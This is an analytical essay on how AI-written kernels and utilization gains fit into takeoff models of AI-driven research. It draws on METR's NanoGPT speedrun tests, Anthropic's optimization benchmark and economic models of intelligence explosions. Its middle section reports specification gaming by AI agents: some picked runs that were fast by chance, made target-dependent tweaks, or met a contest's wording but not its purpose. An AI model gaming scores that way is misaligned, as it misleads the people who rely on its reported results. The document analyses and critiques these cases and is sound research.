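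The agent's kernels would help a developer who relied on the compiler, but on average they run at only 77% of the library's speed. A developer who already used the library would in practice swap in only the faster kernels, which were two of the eight. One of these was sparse attention, where the library's version suited a different pattern of zeros and was slower than the compiler's code. The agent also failed to produce correct code for two attention kernels where careful scheduling matters most. It used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, with 144 attempts, so a stronger model might well do better.

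A system's measured speedup can depend heavily on the baseline. *MaxKernel* (2026) describes another agent for TPUs. For one type of attention, it cut the running time by 8.68% compared with a kernel written by people. For a different kind of layer, it made a training step up to 4.70x faster than plain code with no special kernel.

Gains over good code seem to range mostly from a few percent to about 30%. *CAKE* (2026) started from a kernel in FlashInfer, a library for serving language models, and submitted a version that takes 18 to 23% less time across 35 matrix shapes. If such a kernel accounted for 5% of a job's running time, as AlphaEvolve's did, the whole job would take about 1% less time. The "over 20x faster" in the subtitle of *Aster* (2026) refers to how quickly the system makes discoveries. Aster's kernel for an operation used in predicting protein structures ran in 1,114 microseconds,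 compared with 1,161 for the previous AI-written version, a gain of 4%.

The measured speed-up also depends on the test inputs and the baseline. An agent can tune a kernel to the few matrix shapes in a benchmark, and *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) warns that speed-ups measured this way shrink in production. Its own agent started from deliberately slow attention kernels, and almost any competent version would be far faster than those. For its baseline, the paper instead uses the kernel already in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and tests it and the finished kernel on identical inputs.

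### Anthropic's 52x

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Each model receives code that trains a small AI model and must cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version has to pass the tests of correctness that applied to the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

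The article doesn't report how well optimized the starting code was, but the 52x speed-up shows that it was slow. If Claude left the arithmetic and the number format unchanged, the original code used less than 2% of the hardware's peak (100 ÷ 52). Claude may have found ways to do less arithmetic, in which case the starting utilization could have been higher. Either way, code that trains at 40% MFU can gain at most 2.5x from systems work in the same format.

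Anthropic says much the same in a footnote, which cautions that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and isn't a real-world training speed-up. The company considers the comparison between models more informative. The rise from 3x to 52x on the same code is strong evidence that models have become much better at optimizing slow code, but weak evidence of how much compute Anthropic saves, because its engineers have presumably spent years removing this kind of waste from its main training code.

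The skill could still be useful to a developer. Researchers write a lot of experimental code that nobody optimizes because it will run only a few times, and an agent could speed it up cheaply. The saving would depend on how much of the developer's compute such code uses, and Anthropic hasn't published that figure.

### AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun offers a harder test, since people have been optimizing its code since 2024. By April 2026 its official history credited four records to AI systems, each together with a person. METR describes what the systems changed:

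| Record | AI system | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Distributed training, and control of the extra connections between layers |
| 60 | Locus | A fused kernel for calculating the loss |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access in a kernel |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and a stage of training on short texts |

Records 60 and 69 are kernel work. Records from number 19 onward cut the time by about 1.3% each on average, so two average records would cut it by less than 3% together.

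METR rates all four changes as shallow or moderate, but recent human records look similar. Station also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. The teams that set the four records didn't disclose how much compute they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

METR measured this with its own agents and published the results in July 2026. It compared agents and people by their *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find easy gains quickly and then stall, so they achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

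To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They had spent about 24 hours on each of six records, which together improved the time by 9.8%. They spent most of those hours on ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six known records. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

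At that rate, a person would need about 2,200 hours to reach a 4x speed-up, compared with four to eight hours in Anthropic's task. This gap is probably the clearest sign of how different the two starting points are.

METR then gave six AI models the code from record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days on GPU time and on running the model. All six appeared to make progress, but the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and those two models had been selecting runs that were fast by chance. The other four had horizons of between $600 and $3,300.

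Claude Opus 4.8 was the most successful, with a confirmed gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed their changes and would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that depended too closely on the exact target, such as freezing part of the model once the loss came within 0.001 of it.

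Most of these gains weren't systems gains. Opus 4.8 got most of its improvement by rebalancing the stages of training so that the run needed about 60 fewer steps, which reduces the FLOP. The clearest systems gain was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, worth about 0.4%, or a compute multiplier of 1.004x. GPT-5.5 found it by measuring where each step spent its time.

The horizons are rough, partly because they depend heavily on the assumed human cost. At $1,000 per 1%, the two best models' horizons fall to $120 and $160, while at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper set-up would have found much larger gains. Record 78 already contained changes by AI systems, which had presumably taken some of the gains that agents find easily. METR tested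 agents working alone, so the study doesn't measure how much they help a human expert.

An agent with a low horizon can still be worth running. A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, a hundred times what METR spent on its most expensive agents. But the gain has to carry over to the large run, and the maintainer thought that many of the agents' changes were less useful for other models.

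Agents exploit the scoring in other contests too. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly, in which Anthropic's model Fable improved on a solution from Hiverge. An audit found that part of the apparent gain came from changes that followed the wording of the rules but not their purpose. Anyone who converts an agent's speed-up into a compute multiplier should re-run and review the solution first.

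### Production code in 2026

Newer results from production code don't include a second figure for training a leading model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the announcement, says that Google now regularly uses the agent to help design its chips, and reports a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. It gives no new number for Gemini, and Google Cloud was still quoting the original 1% and 0.7% in a post updated in July 2026. Google may have made further gains without publishing them.

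Google's customers report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made one kind of model about 4x faster to train and run. These figures cover the whole job, so they don't need converting with Amdahl's law. But Klarna's model also got better, which a faster kernel alone wouldn't achieve, so some of the gain may be algorithmic. Both companies probably started from less optimized code than Google did.

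*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that Meta has used on an even wider range of code. It writes kernels for the models that choose which advertisements to show, on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and on Meta's own. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 17x over ordinary PyTorch code. Even at 17x, speeding up a kernel that takes 5% of the running time would save less than 5% of the total. Some large gains are to be expected, because an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip, and Meta needs thousands of versions. The agent reduces those weeks to hours.

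Some of these kernels are valuable because they let a whole model run on a new chip, even if the operation they perform involves almost no arithmetic. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this benefit. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if just one of them has no kernel for a new chip, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers. In one production model, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to requests that have to finish within 100 milliseconds.

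## Where do takeoff models put systems efficiency?

The main takeoff models have no separate variable for utilization. In models that fix the stock of chips and treat everything else as software, utilization gains count as software, at least by definition. In models that multiply software efficiency by training FLOP, the gains count as extra compute if the developer uses the saved time for a larger run, and otherwise don't appear. Some models define software the first way but use numbers from data that measure it the second way.

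A takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast AI improves once AI does much of the research. The models below build on a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Research effort produces improvements, and past improvements change how hard the next ones are to find:

Ṡ = R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, Ṡ is the increase in S per unit of time, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.25, each doubling of S lowers its growth rate by 16% unless research effort rises.

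The models use different letters for the same things. In one notation, the other quantities are:

- Q, the capability of the AI systems
- T, training compute
- E, experiment compute
- K, research inference compute, which runs the AI researchers
- L, research labour, whether people or AI systems do it

### Efficiency per FLOP

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) set out an early model of this kind, which is summarised in *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks and assumed that AI can do more of them as effective compute, S × T, grows. The research input is determined by the share of tasks AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute that runs the AI. A formula like Jones's then turns that input into a higher S. Better software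 therefore raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the research and improve software faster.

In this model S multiplies training compute, so it is measured in effective FLOP per FLOP. A kernel that raises utilization from 40% to 50% doesn't change that ratio. The gain enters through T if the developer trains a larger model in the same time. Otherwise it is left out, unless it is counted as hardware progress. That could happen because the framework includes hardware research, and an analyst who measured the price of compute by the FLOP that chips deliver per dollar would record a faster kernel as a cheaper chip.

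The result is sensitive to these inputs. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and updating the model for this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Counting the same utilization gain in both trends would make the median earlier than it should be.

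The AI Futures Project's own model also uses effective compute, but it pays more attention to *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, the rate at which a project gets experiments done:

Ṡ = S^(1−β) × taste × throughput

An AI system's taste grows as a power τ of its effective compute, so taste is proportional to (S × T)^τ. If AI does all the research, and T and throughput are fixed, then Ṡ is proportional to S^(1−β+τ), and the growth rate Ṡ/S is proportional to S^(τ−β). Progress speeds up if τ is greater than β, meaning taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity and expects it to drive most of the fastest takeoffs.

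A utilization gain on all of a project's chips would enter these equations through training compute and experiment compute, not through S. More training FLOP would improve taste through T, and more experiments would raise throughput. The second effect could be large, because in this model automated coding helps less and less as experiment compute becomes the limit, and faster kernels would ease that limit. A forecaster would have to add the gain by hand as extra compute, after checking that the compute forecast doesn't already include it.

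### Copies on fixed hardware

Two papers from Forethought, a research organisation, define software much more broadly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes software as "basically everything other than raw computer hardware", from new learning algorithms to "efficiency tweaks". Better kernels clearly count as software under this definition. Eth and Davidson ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a constant amount of hardware.

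Their toy model shows how the loop works. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the researcher takes half as much computing power to run, so the same chips can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. For real research, the feedback parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, and progress speeds up if r is above 1.

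In the toy model, a kernel that lets the same chips generate twice as much text counts as a full doubling of software, because the chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, even though each researcher still needs the same amount of arithmetic. Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson also count improvements in capability. Such an improvement "doubles" software if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their number would.

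Utilization also affects how many AI researchers a developer starts with. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power needed to train a leading model today could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Estimating the number of copies by dividing the training FLOP/s by the FLOP/s each copy needs would assume that chips reach the same utilization in training and in generating text. If utilization were 40% in training and 10% in generating text, the developer could run only a quarter of the copies calculated this way. Better kernels for generating text would then let the developer run more AI researchers, which counts as a software gain under this definition.

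The evidence that Eth and Davidson use doesn't match the definition so well. They estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is roughly midway between two other figures. One is the eight-month doubling time from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which counts FLOP and so excludes kernel gains. The other is an informal estimate that the amount of text a dollar buys from a model of given quality doubles every 3.6 months, which includes kernel gains along with cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The six-month figure therefore includes some of the systems gains, but nobody can say how much.

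Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns the argument into equations. Leaving out some constants, they are:

- Ṡ = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)
- R = L^α × E^(1−α)
- L = d × S

The first is Jones's formula. The second combines labour and experiment compute into research effort, with α as the weight on labour. The third assumes AI does all the research, so labour grows in proportion to software. Davidson and Houlden hold E constant. Substituting the second and third equations into the first makes Ṡ proportional to S^(1−β+λα), so each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up when λα is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λα/β is above 1. With their middle values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25), each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

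They describe a doubling of software as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI "with the same compute", which could mean the same chips or the same FLOP. An appendix suggests they mean the same chips. It lists ways to run models more efficiently: distillation, pruning (removing parameters), reusing earlier results, and quantisation (storing parameters in fewer bits). All except quantisation can reduce the number of operations. Quantisation leaves the number unchanged but lets the chip perform the operations faster or spend less time waiting for memory. It can increase the number of copies only if "the same compute" means the same chips, so S in this model should include systems efficiency.

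The equations still leave out part of the benefit, because S affects research only through labour. A faster training kernel would also let the same chips run more experiments, but E stays constant, so the equations don't count those extra experiments.

Faster kernels do fit naturally into one variant of the model. As progress speeds up, the time needed to train each new generation becomes a bottleneck, so Davidson and Houlden assume that developers use part of their software gains to shorten training runs. Each time the pace of progress doubles, the length of a run has to halve. If software would otherwise have doubled five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times, because one doubling goes to shortening the run. A kernel gain can contribute directly to that extra doubling, because it shortens training without changing the model.

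The ceiling on software is harder to reconcile with the definition. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI systems that can do all AI research. They estimate this distance in training FLOP. Part of it is the gap between the 1e28 FLOP they assume for training such a system and the 1e24 FLOP they assume for a human lifetime of learning. Better kernels don't close that gap. Developers training at 40% utilization would exhaust their kernel gains after another 2.5x, or 0.4 of an order of magnitude. In the model, r barely falls over that 2.5x, because 0.4 is a small fraction of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude to the limit.

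### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more general version of the loop, which doesn't depend on a particular formula for research. They ask when AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without any growth in inputs from outside, such as human labour and training compute. They define S (their A) as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their baseline model has two relationships:

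- Ṡ = f(S, Q, L): improvements depend on current efficiency, on the capability of AI systems and on human labour
- Q = q(S, T): capability depends on efficiency and training compute

We can find the condition by raising S by 1% while holding L and T fixed. This directly changes Ṡ by φ percent, where φ is the *self-feedback elasticity*. (An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%.) Because improvements usually get harder to find, φ is usually below 1. Raising S also raises capability, Q, by κ percent. Each 1% increase in Q raises Ṡ by ψ percent, so this adds ψκ percent. In total, Ṡ rises by φ + ψκ percent.

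The growth rate of software is Ṡ/S. Its denominator has risen by 1%, so the growth rate goes up only if the numerator has risen by more than 1%:

φ + ψκ > 1

For example, if φ = 0.5, κ = 1 and ψ = 0.4, the total is 0.9, and the percentage growth rate of software falls as software improves. If ψ is 0.6 instead, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises.

The same condition applies to the earlier models. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, φ is 1 − β and the loop through AI labour contributes λα. Their middle values give 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05, just above the threshold of 1. In the AI Futures Project's model, the loop through taste contributes τ.

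In a note published by METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress (ψ) the most uncertain relationship in the model. Their paper's rough calibration puts the loop below the threshold for now, but they think the loop is getting stronger.

### Kernels as one part of efficiency

The elasticities can change as AI improves, so a loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and kernels are one of their examples. They divide efficiency into two parts and suppose that AI helps to improve only the second. If a training run needs both processes and their costs add up, then:

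1/S = 1/S₁ + 1/S₂

In this case the elasticity of S with respect to S₂ is S/S₂, which is the second process's share of the total time, as in Amdahl's law. The kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up took roughly 5% of Gemini's training time, so a 1% improvement in that kernel raises overall efficiency by about 0.05%. The feedback loop from the kernel through capability and back is therefore about a twentieth as strong as it would be if the kernel took all of the training time, and it weakens as the kernel gets faster.

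Their second reason for a growth spurt is that kernel efficiency has limited room to improve. If it is 50% today, they point out, it can only double, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. They also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in optimizing inference. So the systems work that AI can speed up soonest may also be the first to reach its limit.

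An analyst could deal with this by giving systems efficiency its own equation, using the framework in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The model has several research sectors. Each can make research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point where growth in the equations becomes infinite.

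As Cunningham and colleagues present the mathematics, the elasticities go into a table, or matrix, with one row and one column per sector. Each entry gives the percentage rise in one sector's rate of improvement when another sector's level rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1. With two sectors, neither of which can sustain acceleration alone, the condition is:

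(1 − a) × (1 − b) < c × d

Here a and b are the two sectors' effects on themselves, and c and d are their effects on each other. As an invented example, suppose the first sector is learning algorithms, with a = 0.8, and the second is systems work, with b = 0.5. The left side is then 0.1. If systems work speeds up algorithm research with an elasticity of 0.3, and better algorithms speed up systems work with an elasticity of 0.4, the right side is 0.12 and progress accelerates, although neither sector's progress would accelerate alone. If the 0.3 falls to 0.2 as kernels approach their ceiling, the right side drops to 0.08 and the acceleration ends. A model with a single S can't represent this kind of stop, because it has to treat kernel gains as part of one pool of software with one rate of diminishing returns.

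Cunningham and colleagues build a two-sector model of this kind in an appendix, with training efficiency in one sector and inference efficiency in the other. Inference efficiency multiplies raw inference compute K to give the effective compute for running AI researchers. A faster kernel for generating text belongs in the inference sector, provided K measures chip-time. In principle, this extra feedback loop could push the whole system over the threshold. They think the loop is weak at present, because in METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. If extra inference compute produces no more research, more efficient inference doesn't help either. That evidence comes from a single contest in which most of the easy gains had already been found, so the loop could be stronger in other kinds of research.

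### A 700-fold fall in training time

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines S mainly in terms of training compute but illustrates it with training time. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and conclude that S rose 700-fold.

That conclusion follows only if the chips performed the same number of operations per second at the start and at the end, which they didn't. The 700-fold gain is presumably Whitfill's 707x, of which 17x to 26x came from performing the FLOP faster. Under the paper's definition, with compute measured in FLOP, S rose only by the remaining 27x to 41x. Faster execution accounts for 43 to 50% of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

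According to the footnote, a fuller account would include performance on practical tasks and how progress depends on scale, but the footnote doesn't mention utilization or number formats. The passage on kernel ceilings has the same problem. Kernel efficiency can be part of S only if S measures time or chip-hours.

The 700-fold gain does not enter the paper's calibration, which uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the headline result. But a reader could easily take the gain, which is about 2.5x a year over seven years, as confirmation of the 3x, when the 2.5x is per hour on the same chips and the 3x is per FLOP. The comparable per-FLOP rate for GPT-2 is only 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

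The mismatch would cause a serious error if someone combined the 700 with training records. Suppose a developer ran the 2019 code and the 2026 code on the same machine for the same length of time. The new code would perform 17 to 26 times as many FLOP, and each FLOP would achieve 27 to 41 times as much. The low end of each range pairs with the high end of the other, so the correct total is about 700. An analyst who set S to 700 and took T from the FLOP records would get between 12,000 and 18,000, because both factors would include the systems gains.

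Either of two corrections would work. One is to keep the definition of S and replace 700 with 27 to 41. The other is to keep the 700, define S as the inverse of the chip-hours needed on a fixed type of chip, and measure training compute in chip-hours too. The second would take more work, since the paper's supplementary figure for the growth of training compute, 4x to 5x a year, is measured in FLOP.

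### Fixed chips or fixed FLOP

The phrase "holding compute fixed" is ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier example of a thousand chips running for 30 days, suppose an AI system writes the kernels that raise their utilization from 40% to 50%.

If "fixed compute" means fixed chips, the 1.25x gain must come from software, because the hardware hasn't changed. If it means fixed FLOP, software efficiency hasn't changed, and a developer who spends the six saved days on more training has increased compute.

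This affects what counts as self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues require acceleration without growth in outside inputs, and training compute is one of those inputs. When they measure it in FLOP, the gain from a kernel written by an AI system inside the loop still counts as growth in an outside input, so acceleration through kernels could never count as self-sustaining. If chips are held fixed instead, that acceleration counts as self-sustaining for as long as it lasts.

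These are again the FLOP split and the hardware split of effective compute. If a model holds FLOP fixed, only S can improve, but if it holds chips fixed, utilization can improve too. Both splits give the same effective compute today but different forecasts, because the model lets research improve whatever it counts as software and holds fixed whatever it counts as compute.

In some models the choice also changes how much a given gain is worth. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of past algorithmic progress pays off only at large scale. To show what this could imply, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

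Q = min(S, T) × T

Once S exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up, and capability stays at T². A utilization gain of 1.25x on the same chips then raises T by 1.25x and capability by 1.56x. An analyst who counted that gain in S would predict no improvement. The paper doesn't claim that AI works like this, and suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs only because compute was growing, and might look for different ones if compute were fixed. But if compute limits real progress even partly in this way, utilization gains are worth more than equal gains in algorithmic efficiency when the number of chips stops growing.

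For models of a software intelligence explosion, the meaning that holds chips fixed is better. Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant because making new chips involves slow physical processes, which software improvements can avoid. A new kernel avoids them just as a new learning algorithm does. An analyst can use either meaning, as long as the definition, the growth rates and the ceiling all use the same meaning.

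The table compares the models in the common notation.

| Model | What S measures | Equation for research progress | How better software feeds back | Where a utilization gain falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Effective FLOP per training FLOP | Jones's formula, with R from automated tasks, people, E and K | S × T automates more research tasks | Training compute, or nowhere |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | AI research output on fixed hardware, in equivalent copies | S doubles r times per doubling of cumulative research | The same chips run more or better AI researchers | Software |
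| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Copies that the same compute can run, or the equivalent in capability | Ṡ = a × (L^α × E^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β) | L grows in proportion to S, while E stays fixed | Software, but the ceiling is in FLOP |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Effective FLOP per training FLOP | Ṡ = S^(1−β) × taste × throughput | S × T improves coding and research taste | Training compute and experiment compute |
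| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Level of technology in each research sector | A semi-endogenous growth equation like Jones's for each sector, with links between sectors | Each sector helps the others, and higher output pays for research | The sector to which the analyst assigns it |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability | Ṡ = f(S, Q, L) | S raises Q, which raises Ṡ | Training compute if measured in FLOP; software in the 700-fold illustration and the kernel example |

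## Does a systems gain multiply research compute or training compute?

A systems gain multiplies only the compute that runs the improved code, which can include research compute, training compute, and the compute that runs AI researchers. Faster code for the final training run improves the next model once, while faster code for experiments speeds up research for as long as the developer uses it. A takeoff model with a single number for systems efficiency is therefore accurate only if the same gain applies to all of a developer's work.

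### Three separate factors

Suppose a developer divides its chips between the final training run, experiments, and AI systems that do research. Let m_T, m_E and m_K be the factors by which new code raises the useful work per chip-hour in these three uses. Each factor comes from applying Amdahl's law to that use. For example, AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication kernel gave an m_T of about 1.01 for Gemini. Google hasn't published what share of its experiments' running time the kernel takes up, so m_E could be larger or smaller than m_T.

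The gain in the final run enters effective compute directly:

effective compute = m_T × T × S

The other two change how fast S, software efficiency, grows:

growth rate of S = c × (m_E × E)^b × (m_K × K)^a × S^(−β)

T, E and K are the compute that each use would get with the old code. The exponent b is the percentage by which progress speeds up when experiment compute rises by 1%, and a is the corresponding percentage for the compute that runs AI researchers. As before, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and c covers everything that stays fixed, including human researchers. Dividing the new values by the old ones shows that effective compute rises once by a factor of m_T, and the pace of algorithmic progress rises by a factor of m_E^b × m_K^a.

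Some published models keep only one of the research terms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so a is zero. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that compute only runs AI researchers, so b is zero. Tadepalli warns that the model can't show whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training would stop an acceleration.

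Tadepalli's model also shows why *a* should rise as AI takes over more of the research. Tasks that only people can do limit research output, so extra AI labour adds little when there are many such tasks. Suppose AI labour is ten times human labour. With Tadepalli's middle value for how easily tasks substitute for one another, an m_K of 1.2 raises research output by about 3% if AI can do half the tasks, and by about 18% if it can do 90% of them.

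### A gain of 1.2x

A worked example can use b = 0.5 and a = 0.3, the values in Davidson and Houlden's rough estimate for Forethought of how much AI researchers would speed up progress. They give labour and compute equal weights of 0.5, then lower the weight on extra AI copies to 0.3 to allow for duplicated work. They estimate that effective compute has recently grown about 10x a year. At that rate, a 1.2x increase takes log(1.2) ÷ log(10) = 0.079 years, or 29 days.

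| Where useful work per chip-hour rises 1.2x | Effective compute of the next model | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run only | 1.2x, worth 29 days of progress | unchanged |
| Experiments only | unchanged at first | 9.5% faster |
| AI researchers only | unchanged at first | 5.6% faster |
| All three | 1.2x, worth 29 days of progress | 15.7% faster |

How soon the experiment gain outweighs the training gain depends on how much of the 10x annual growth is algorithmic. Davidson and Houlden assume half on a logarithmic scale, or about 3.2x a year. Speeding up algorithmic progress by 9.5% then adds about 17 days of overall progress each year, so the experiment gain takes about 20 months to match the 29 days from the training gain. If algorithms account for a third of the growth, it takes 30 months. The size of the gain hardly matters, since a 1.05x gain would take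 about 21 months.

These times assume that the research speed-up doesn't shrink. At any given level of software, progress stays 9.5% faster for as long as the gain lasts, but faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. With Davidson and Houlden's β of 0.25, and other research inputs growing just fast enough to keep progress steady, the 20 months become about 28. The total benefit is then limited to making software 1.44 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, equal to two successive training gains of 1.2x.

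The gain may also be temporary. If engineers would have written the same kernels a year later, the developer then loses its advantage in training compute but keeps the 17 days' worth of algorithms it found early.

The least certain number is the elasticity of 0.5 for experiments. According to Forethought, researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 scenario thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies an elasticity of only 0.22. At that elasticity, a 1.2x gain speeds up progress by 4% and takes nearly four years to match the training gain. Spending data suggest a higher elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models and that 90% of OpenAI's research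 and training compute in 2024 went to work other than final runs. Together, these estimates imply an elasticity for experiments of very roughly 0.6, at which matching the training gain takes about 16 months.

A gain in training compute can also speed up research, because better models make researchers more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that Epoch's capability index rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, so a 1.2x gain adds about 1.2 points. They calculate that each point has recently made researchers at most 9% more productive. That calculation uses a self-reported figure from Anthropic's staff, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. If each point adds 9%, a 1.2x training gain makes researchers up to 11% more productive, which speeds up research by up to about 5% if labour has a weight of 0.5. The training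 gain therefore isn't purely a one-time step in capability, though the research speedup starts only when the new model is ready.

Developers can also move chips from one use to another. Suppose final runs use 10% of the chips and experiments use the other 90%. If only the final run gets 1.2x more efficient and stays the same size, one-sixth of its chips become free for experiments. Experiment compute then rises by less than 2%, and research speeds up by about 0.9%. If only experiments get 1.2x more efficient and the developer runs the same number of them, 15% of all the chips become free. Moving those chips to the final run makes it 2.5 times as large, which is equivalent to about 145 days of progress. A kernel that speeds up experiments can therefore improve the final model far more than one that speeds up the final run, provided that the developer has enough data for the larger run.

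### Evidence on compute and labour

The exponents a and b describe small changes. For large ones, it matters whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how AI developers' purchases changed with prices. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is the percentage by which a developer should increase compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and adding researchers can keep speeding up progress on fixed compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps the pace of research however many researchers there are.

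Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job listings, and the price of compute from GPU rental rates. Developers don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

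With total research compute as the input, they found σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run, measured as research compute divided by training compute, they found σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments. The gap persists when they use only DeepMind, whose wage data are best (2.30 and −0.01), or only data from 2020 onward (1.49 and −0.77).

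The estimate near zero is partly built into the method. The method assumes that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, and this version also controls for training compute, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation. If headcounts had stayed constant, the result would have been exactly zero whatever the true value. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong, because the number of near-frontier experiments is held constant in their data. The one-third assumption also looks doubtful, since the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research used about nine times as much compute as final runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio had stayed the same from year to year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

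The disagreement matters little for a single kernel. The table shows how much total research effort rises when one input grows and the other stays fixed, assuming both start with equal weight.

| σ | Source of the value | One input grows 1.2x | One input grows 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, total research compute | 1.10x | 35x |
| 1 | Davidson and Houlden's assumption | 1.10x | 10x |
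| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, with a corrected price of compute | 1.09x | 7x |
| 0.71 | US manufacturing | 1.09x | 4x |
| 0 | Close to Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 1x | 1x |

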